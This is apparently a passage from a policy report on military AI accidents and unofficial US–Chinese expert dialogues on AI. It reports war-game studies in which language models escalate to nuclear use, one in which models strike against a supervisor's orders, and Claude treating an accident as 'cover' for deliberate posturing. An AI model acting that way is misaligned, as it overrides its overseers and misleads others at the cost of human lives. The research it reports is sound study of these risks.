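These results count against the strongest version of the worry, that officers simply approve whatever the screen recommends. But the experiment was a 12-minute survey taken for a small course bonus, in conditions very different from those in a command post under attack. It could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people overlook a danger that the machine has not flagged. It also tested individuals, while the Patriot crews worked under procedures that required them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues accept that such procedures could produce errors even among well-calibrated officers. They also cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators might therefore be less vigilant with a good early-warning system than with a mediocre one.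 The military sample was entirely American, so the experiment offers no evidence on how Chinese officers would behave.

### Crises played by language models

Other researchers have tested what language models do when they make decisions without a human operator. Militaries are interested in these experiments more as a test of the advice such models might give than as a plan for automated command. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model control all eight invented nations in each 14-day simulation. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races between the nations,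 and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Violence rose suddenly, in ways that were hard to predict.

A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

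At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, and the percentages that Payne reports correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
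|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline, and in all of its appearances in games with one. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently in another.

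Payne also built accidents into the game, which makes it more relevant to inadvertent escalation than most such studies. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident learned that the action was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider, but still limited, nuclear campaign in the other. Models could have explained accidents in their public statements, but in several passages that Payne quotes, they treat them as an advantage instead. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

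The 95 percent figure comes from games whose rules rewarded escalation, so it should not be read as a forecast. Whichever side escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded therefore lost territory, and no rule penalized a player for the people its weapons would have killed. In some scenarios, the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

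*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent or scoring. The team, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight American and Chinese models as multiple-choice questions. They varied which real country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

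Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any of the eight models, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ ≈ 45%

A low rate per answer can thus add up to a high rate per crisis. But this does not explain why Claude used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games and never recommended their use in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. Jensen and colleagues tested a slightly later version of Claude, but the incentives in Payne's game probably account for much of the difference.

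The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since the models sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first when they advised China. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite.

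A model's country of origin did little to predict how often it chose nuclear options. GLM and DeepSeek, which chose them most often, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose them least often. A government that worried only about the other side's models would overlook the risks from its own.

None of these experiments shows what a military would do with such a model. Officers would probably give it classified documents, restrict its options and treat its answer as one opinion among several. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models are more reckless than the people they would advise. The studies do show that a model's advice can change for reasons that should not matter, such as asking the same question again, so a single reassuring test is weak evidence.

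### A US–China war game with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compares AI models with people in a scenario close to the one that worries participants in expert dialogues. Its 214 human participants had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research and worked in 48 teams. Each team played American officials advising the president in a crisis near Taiwan, in which many small vessels of China's maritime militia faced a US aircraft carrier and its escorts.

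The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Some were told that it was accurate and others that it was not, and the description of its crew's training also varied. Regardless of their advice, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that either was trying to escalate or wanted to keep things as they were.

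China's behaviour changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is worrying if it means that senior advisers would set the same rules for a poor weapon as for a good one. The West Point cadets, by contrast, did respond to information about testing. With only 48 teams, however, the game could have missed a moderate effect. The result on China's behaviour gives some support to the argument for talks, since it suggests that the course of a crisis after an accident depends on what each side sees the other do next.

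Three versions of ChatGPT then played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Some of the models were more willing than people to let the AI weapon select targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that militaries should be cautious about following such models' recommendations.

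The study's main limitation is that every team played the American side. The experimenters scripted China's reaction and acknowledge that their participants leaned towards a US perspective. The game therefore cannot show how Chinese officials would interpret a misfire that killed Chinese citizens. A game with players from both countries could show this, and some dialogues hold scenario exercises for that purpose.

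### The case that AI lowers the risk

People also sometimes make fatal mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result in favor of their own wrong judgment. Researchers call this tendency algorithm aversion.

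The experiments suggest that people often reject correct advice from AI. Both the cadets and the public did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer, so the figures do not prove that they distrusted AI. Whatever the reason, an officer can start a crisis by dismissing a correct report that an approaching aircraft is civilian, just as he or she can by believing a false report of a missile.

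Better software could also spare duty officers some alarms by discarding false missile tracks, and faster analysis could leave more time for a decision. Patriot had successes too, according to the Defense Science Board's task force, which judged that the system had definitely or probably stopped all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. Supporters also argue that a machine is less prone to act out of anger or panic. Payne's results cast doubt on that advantage. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models without it may not share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

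Whether AI lowers the risk overall depends on how well people can tell its good advice from its bad. Some evidence suggests that they can learn to. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who lacked confidence in their own judgment used the AI's advice more accurately if they knew more about AI, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70. West Point's cadets, however, followed less bad advice than the public but rejected just as much good advice, so training that reduces one error may not reduce the other. A military could also use the time that AI saves to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully, and the pace of the Iran war suggests that militaries are tempted to do so.

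### The missing record of failures

Settling this argument would require records of how often military AI fails, how often people catch those failures, and how often people fail without AI, but almost none of these records are public. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although armed forces began automating air defence decades earlier.

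Even the military using an AI system may not record some of its failures. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can perform well in the conditions its developers tested and badly elsewhere, for reasons its operators cannot see. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. No binding standards govern how states design, test or deploy such systems.

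Because transparency can compromise security, armed forces have a reason to keep the failures they find secret. Each therefore learns mainly from its own accidents, and may know least about the faults that could make a rival's systems appear to attack. Fujimoto and Benz argue that countries need to talk to each other to identify the specific risks of military AI. Experts from rival states could start with cases such as the Patriot shootdowns, which they can discuss in some technical detail without asking either government to release new information.

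## Who meets, and how an unofficial dialogue is run

A convenor, usually a think tank, brings together experts from rival states to discuss cases such as the Patriot shootdowns. It chooses the subject and invites the participants. A funder, often a private foundation, pays for travel and staff. The teams meet in a third country, agree on what they may repeat outside the room, and work through an agenda that may lead to a joint text. Afterwards, each team tells its own government what it heard.

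Most public accounts of these meetings come from participants or organisers, who have reason to describe the talks as useful. Outsiders have no minutes to check these accounts against.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented dialogue grew out of the July 2019 World Peace Forum, a security conference hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which included a session on AI. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), about holding US–China talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at the Brookings Institution webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said there that it involved only two countries because earlier nuclear norms had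 begun between the superpowers and then spread, and Meserole hoped that norms for AI would do the same.

The teams met for a day in Beijing in October 2019 and for another in Munich in February 2020. The pandemic moved the third round online that October. They kept the discussions and findings confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, each published an essay. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. Allen described an agenda with four groups of questions:

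- Are there targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack, or areas where nobody should use them?
- How can human oversight and proportionate force prevent unintended escalation?
- Should there be limits on the data used to train weapons, and should states promise not to corrupt each other's training data?
- What should the United States and China do to build international norms?

The teams' answers were more general than the questions. Both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the talks should continue. Allen did not list any targets, areas or types of data that the teams had agreed to put off limits. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify the human's role at each level.

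Fu also wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen's list does not include this prohibition. Read literally, it might rule out every system in use, since no existing software clearly understands responsibility. Fu may have meant only badly designed systems, but the essay is unclear on this. The teams later addressed this kind of ambiguity in their glossaries.

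By the spring of 2024, the experts had also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over that decision that November.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the talks. Because the money is private, neither government has to sponsor a meeting with its rival, but a funder can have its own aims. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, promoted the slogan "no harm to citizens" in his opening remarks at the 2025 webinar. He also spoke at the close of the 12th round, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. Brookings told the webinar audience that it was committed to independence and that speakers' views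 were their own.

Brookings says the meetings take place in neutral countries. At least three rounds were held in Munich, which hosts a large security conference every February. Germany is an American ally, so Munich is neutral only in that neither team comes from there.

The American team's leaders have included Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Xiao described a Chinese pool of nearly 30 experts, who do not all attend every round but meet among themselves between rounds. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 of them, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

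Meserole credited several habits with building trust. The teams published nothing at first, which took some pressure off the conversation. They also left time for dinners and private talks, and the relationships formed at the first two rounds helped when the meetings moved online.

Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered how AI can fail. If each side believes the other is ignorant of these failures, each will expect its rival to rush unsafe systems into service and will have a reason to cut its own testing to keep up. Each side could see from the memos that the other's experts understood the dangers, which weakened that reason, but not whether the officers buying weapons understood them too.

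The dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao said at the webinar that sanctions made the talks harder. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, recalled in *From Geneva* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others moved the work forward suddenly. R. David Edelman, another American participant, said that the talks rested on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues.

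### The meeting in Thailand

Another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, during or shortly after the week of the first official US–China talks on AI, which were held in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, the retired general mentioned above, and a former senior US official who asked not to be named. Both asked DefenseScoop to hold the story until the meeting was over.

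The anonymous former official said that the Chinese side first wanted to discuss broad principles, while the Americans pushed for practical cases. In one role-play between two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hit the other's aircraft and killed its pilot. The algorithm had made a mistake and nobody had meant to attack, but the players found that neither country would believe the other's explanation. An honest government would have a chance of proving that the death was an accident only if it had documented its safety standards and testing beforehand. The former official thought that this result persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss technical details.

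A discussion of acceptable error rates went less well. A Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent, and the Americans asked whether a 25 percent risk of an accident was acceptable. The participant replied by asking whether the loss would be "one dead American". The former official conceded that this might have been a joke, but remembered the exchange as contentious. The exchange also shows that experts need to define an error rate before they can debate what level is acceptable. A 25 percent error rate could mean that a quarter of missions end in an accident, or that a quarter of individual identifications are wrong and people catch most of them.

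Around 2020, when Shanahan joined, the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It then moved on to testing and evaluation. In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards, including guidance on how a military should investigate a serious accident and correct the fault before using the equipment again. Before the trip, they had met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and they planned to brief them afterwards.

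DefenseScoop does not name the convenor of the Thailand series, but it was probably INHR. INHR has run a multilateral dialogue since 2018, the same year that AI talks began in the Thailand series, according to the former official. In December 2024, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a paper on testing military AI, which also covered accident investigations. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper and refers readers to INHR for the full text. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a mediation organisation in Geneva, had earlier convened a two-year consultation on a draft code of conduct, also with American, Chinese and other experts. This consultation may have been an earlier stage of the same effort, but the published accounts do not confirm this.

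### Do Russian experts take part?

Russian experts have taken part in at least one comparable dialogue, run by INHR. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for a side event at UN talks on autonomous weapons, says that all the event's speakers had participated in the dialogue. They included Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy; Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at China's National Defense University; a retired Indian general; and Lauren Kahn, who worked on the automation-bias experiments described above.

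CNAS also mentions Russians at earlier meetings of the group that wrote the testing paper. But it describes the experts who completed the paper as American, Indian, European and Chinese, so Russian experts may have joined the discussions without endorsing the final text. Their presence also does not amount to a regular US–Russian dialogue. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are bilateral, and no Russians appear in their participant lists or in the published summary of the China–Europe series. This is a large gap, given Russia's nuclear arsenal and the risks military AI poses to nuclear command.

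### Four meetings between Chinese and European experts

In October 2023, HD representatives proposed to CISS a dialogue on the risks and governance of military AI, according to CISS (2023). The two organisations held four rounds in 2024 and 2025. The second was on 13 May 2024 (CISS, 2024), and the third was in Seoul that September. CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 30 scholars attended the fourth in Munich on 12 February 2025. The 12th round of the US–China dialogue began in Munich the next day.

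The series started with a list of risks, moved on to scenarios, and ended with ideas for confidence-building measures. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), which came out more than a year after the fourth meeting, says the participants included people from technology companies and international organisations as well as scholars. They agreed on the need to deal with AI-related security risks urgently and to keep talking. The summary also acknowledges differences in priorities but does not say who disagreed about what. This protects the participants, but it means readers can't judge how hard it was to reach consensus.

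CISS and HD recommended inviting representatives of defence and foreign-policy institutions to future meetings as observers. If serving officials accepted, the talks would move from Track 2 towards Track 1.5.

### How the parallel glossaries work

The American and Chinese teams at the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue decided to define their terms after finding that they used the same words differently. Shanahan had a similar experience in the other series. The Chinese text might use "platform" where the Americans said "system", and the two groups misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions.

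A working group drew up the vocabulary. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the experts reached a joint interpretation of 25. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Each team published its first glossary that year. In February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 AI risk terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao said an earlier official project had encouraged them. That project was a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2022 by the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty after ten years of difficult discussion.

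Each team first looks for a term's definition in its own government's documents, or writes one if there is none. The teams then compare their entries and ask why they differ. Finally, each team publishes its own version. They do not merge the entries, because a compromise vague enough for both sides to accept could hide the disagreement they want to understand.

For their entries on autonomous weapons, for example, the American team used a Pentagon directive. The Chinese team, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), used a paper that China had submitted to UN talks in 2022.

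| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action | Two categories: "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate |
| Human control | A weapon can still count as autonomous if a supervisor is able to override it | An unacceptable weapon allows no human intervention during the mission; an acceptable one always remains under human control |
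| Ability to stop it | Does not decide whether the weapon is autonomous | Nobody can stop an unacceptable weapon once it is active |
| Learning | Not required | An unacceptable weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people can predict |
| Effects | Need not be lethal or indiscriminate | An unacceptable weapon is lethal and attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets |

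Under the Chinese definition, an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon should have all five of these characteristics: lethality, full autonomy, irreversibility, indiscriminate killing and the capacity to evolve. Few weapons, if any, would meet that standard. Israel's Harpy, which dives into working radars, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it would probably not be unacceptable under the Chinese one, because it looks for one type of target and does not learn new functions in flight. An American who heard a Chinese expert support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons could therefore think they agreed on far more than they did.

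The two entries on "meaningful human control" differ in another way. CISS's experts note that it is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms the weapon's next action at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes. In the American entry in the Brookings glossary, which comes from a paper by two researchers, meaningful control depends on whether the operator has enough information and training to make a conscious decision. An officer who approves a strike after two seconds might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

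The definitions of "loss of control" differ more subtly. The American entry covers cases where people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes systems that fail to operate in line with human objectives. If a drone flew off course because of a software error but its operator could still call it back, the Chinese definition might apply and the American one might not. During an incident, a message that a military had "lost control" of a drone could therefore alarm its recipient much more than the sender intended.

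Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, argued at the Brookings webinar that these differences show where the two countries perceive risks differently. That is a reasonable claim, but the glossaries have limits. Many of their entries repeat texts that governments have already published, and a military may use a term differently in its classified orders. Both glossaries are also unofficial, so a negotiator can use them to spot a likely misunderstanding but still has to ask what the other government means.

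### A scenario exercise, step by step

Participants use glossaries to compare what they mean by a word, and scenario exercises to show what they would do when a decision depends on it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote many of the scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The teams started with short hypothetical cases and later played games in person, with Americans and Chinese on the same side.

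Schneider left it unclear which country had caused the accident in each scenario, so that participants would not begin by defending their own. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, which Schneider found revealing because each side chose the dangers that worried it most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said almost everyone in the games emphasised the need to keep a human in the loop.

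The China–Europe dialogue used a maritime scenario in which a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. According to CISS (2024), experts at the Seoul meeting sorted the causes of such accidents into technical, human and strategic factors. CISS and HD have published only an outline of the scenario, so the details in the version below are hypothetical.

A naval patrol is in disputed waters at dusk. Its software combines radar and camera images and labels an approaching fishing boat as a disguised military vessel. The organiser pauses the scenario and asks why the software might be wrong. An engineer may suggest that its training data contained too few images of local fishing boats or of boats in poor light. This technical part of the exercise can also expose a misunderstanding about accuracy. As with the Patriot batteries in Iraq, real threats are rare among harmless traffic.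 If 20 of every 1,000 approaching boats are military, and the system classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag 18 military boats and 98 civilian ones. About five out of every six warnings will be false, although the navy can truthfully describe the system as 90 percent accurate.

The captain now has two minutes to act on a recommendation to fire at the boat's engine. The organiser asks what would lead the captain to refuse. Participants have to consider automation bias, the time available, and whether anyone could check the label against another source. They may also find they disagree about human control, since one participant may think it is enough that the captain made the decision, while another may ask what the captain knew.

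In the scenario, the captain fires and two fishermen die. Their government learns about it from a distress call. The organiser asks the players who should contact whom, and what that person is allowed to say. The navy may have the sensor records, the coastguard may be organising the rescue, and the foreign ministry may know nothing yet. Working through these details can reveal specific gaps, such as an office without a telephone number, that a general agreement to "improve communication" would not. CISS and HD listed the lack of standard procedures for communication between agencies and countries among the scenario's main concerns.

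The fishermen's government then has to decide whether the attack was deliberate, while its own warships move closer. The players representing that government can say what evidence they would accept. A statement that the software had failed would probably not be enough, as the Green-Land exercise showed. They might ask when the software issued its warning, or ask for proof that the navy had suspended use of the system. The other team would then have to say whether it could release that information.

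Finally, the organiser reviews the story with the players to find points where the accident could have ended differently. The navy could have tested the software on local boats, given the captain more time, or arranged a contact in advance. The China–Europe dialogue similarly recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages and communicating promptly about incidents.

One weakness of the method is that players usually know more than real officials would. Schneider designed games about accidents that neither side wanted, to find dangers the two countries shared. Players in such a game can take for granted that the incident was an accident, while a government in a real crisis would have to establish that. A second version, in which one side attacked deliberately and pretended that its software had failed, would test whether the proposed safeguards also made deception easier.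 Players also face no public anger or casualties, so their restraint in a game is weak evidence of how leaders would behave.

### How independent are the participants?

If experts only repeat their government's position, the other side learns nothing from them that it couldn't read in official statements. The concern is strongest for the Chinese participants, who need the Communist Party's permission to attend. CISS also carries out research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. In a June 2026 essay, Xiao wrote that China had repeatedly shown it was open to dialogue on AI safety, and that Washington needed "a shift in mindset". Xiao wrote that both countries were responsible for reducing the risks, but did not ask Beijing for a similar change.

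Other Chinese participants have been less predictable. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection, noted China's repeated statements that it does not seek an AI arms race, but argued that neither country was willing to appear weak. Qi thought their rivalry was more dangerous than an ordinary security dilemma because both wanted to use AI to gain an advantage. Sun Chenghao of CISS called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The Chinese experts also disagree with each other about how soon AI might match human abilities across most tasks.

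The American participants also have government ties. Many are former officials, and those who went to Thailand consulted the Pentagon before leaving. But the Americans can criticise their government more freely in public. Hass, for example, called the Biden administration's only official AI meeting with China "shambolic".

The number of dialogues can also make the expert community look larger than it is. Zhang Ling, the retired National Defense University professor, has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the Seoul round of the China–Europe talks and INHR's dialogue. CISS names five other Chinese participants in the Seoul round, and all five are also on its team for the US–China talks. Agreement across several dialogues is weaker evidence of a broad Chinese consensus than it seems, because it may come from some of the same people each time.

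Supporters reply that these experts are useful partly because they are close to the state. A scholar with no contacts in government may speak freely, but has no easy way to pass on what the other side said. The former official interviewed by DefenseScoop described talking to old colleagues over a beer after meetings, and hoped that Chinese participants did something similar. The former official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information about the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and it might get there faster through an intelligence report.

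This is a good reply to the charge that the talks are pointless, but participants who expect a report to reach their superiors still have a reason to avoid unwelcome opinions. Inviting officials as observers, as CISS and HD suggest, would inform governments more directly but could make participants more cautious. Organisers could limit this effect by holding some sessions without observers. The dinners and private conversations that Meserole valued already let participants depart from their prepared remarks in a less formal setting.

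### Missing engineers and missing authority

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, criticise recent Track 2 dialogues on AI for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy or the military and including few technical experts or people from industry. Sun is a member of the CISS team, so the criticism comes partly from an insider. Xu and Sun think scientists would move the conversation from political disputes to practical problems, such as how to test a model.

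The Chinese team's list supports them. Of the 17 people it names, only Liu Wei appears as the head of an engineering laboratory, and none appears as an employee of an AI company. The China–Europe meetings did include technology companies, and HD's earlier consultation involved people with experience in weapons design. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The shortage varies between dialogues and matters most when the subject is technical. In the fishing-boat exercise, diplomats could discuss the telephone call at length without noticing that five out of six warnings were false.

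Inviting more engineers would also create problems. Those who know a military system best may be unable to discuss it, and companies that sell to the armed forces have commercial reasons to defend their products. A retired tester or a university researcher may be easier to invite but may know less about current equipment.

The participants have no authority over their governments, and changing the membership would not give them any. During the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese militaries' approaches to AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one on the panel or in the dialogue could speak directly for either military, and added that the United States had published more of its policies than China had.

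Edelman sees an advantage in this lack of authority, because experts can explore an idea while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials can adopt the idea later or ignore it without having to withdraw an offer. But governments can also disown anything the experts agree on. Even if both teams left the fishing-boat exercise convinced that a navy should report such an accident within an hour, neither navy would have to do so.

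## What secrecy rules out, and what can still be shared

Suppose the navy in the fishing-boat exercise wants to prove that it fired by mistake. Its best evidence is the patrol vessel's own records, which show what the cameras and radar picked up, how the software labelled the boat, and with what level of confidence. The same records would show a rival how badly the cameras work at dusk and what kind of hull the software mistakes for a warship. The rival could use this to disguise its own vessels. If the navy leaves out these details, it protects itself but makes its explanation easier to dismiss.

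The transparency–security trade-off limits what experts from rival countries can tell each other about military AI, but political scientists have studied it most closely in arms control.

### Why inspections are rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would learn more than whether the state is cheating. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat, but unrestricted inspections would remove that fear by catching cheating at once.

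In the model, one state might arm in secret, and another might monitor it and can respond by attacking or by arming as well. In each round, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in a new weapon. Monitoring is more likely to detect an investment if the state is open, but openness may also improve the other state's prospects in a war.

A deal must therefore meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, detection has to be likely enough that cheating does not pay. Under the security requirement, the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the transparency requirement is:

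[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The right side is 9, and the left side reaches 9 when τ is about 0.39, so monitoring must detect at least 39 percent of attempts in each round. If any inspection that detected more than 30 percent would also show the inspectors how to destroy the state's air defences, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides, and there would be no deal. If the inspectors could detect up to 60 percent without learning anything so dangerous, any level between 39 and 60 percent would work.

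In the model, a deal would always be possible if openness had no military disadvantages, however tempting it was to cheat. This relies on the strong assumptions that both states know all the gains and losses, and that monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. False alarms would be a serious problem with AI, because an inspector could easily mistake permitted software for a prohibited weapon.

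Coe and Vaynman's clearest historical case is Iraq, which suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because the regime believed that the United States would use what inspectors found to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each country could count through ordinary spying.

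These cases, together with the Cold War, involved almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They show that the trade-off often arises, but not that it caused every failure to agree. Coe and Vaynman find that it eased from severe to mild between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the resulting treaty included inspections. According to a New Books Network summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible.

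Expert dialogues involve no inspectors, but they raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness because a rival may infer more from a report than its author meant to disclose.

### Why AI is a hard case

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies in two respects. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

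| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on national intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intensive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

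Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". A satellite that catches debris in a net, for example, closely resembles a weapon for disabling other satellites. Vaynman and Volpe claim that technology makes some agreements harder than others, not that it alone decides whether states cooperate.

The distinguishability of a technology's military and civilian uses can be judged by its physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert it to military use. AI software is hard to distinguish by most of these criteria. It has no visible shape, civilian and military developers use the same chips and programming tools, and converting it may take only an update.

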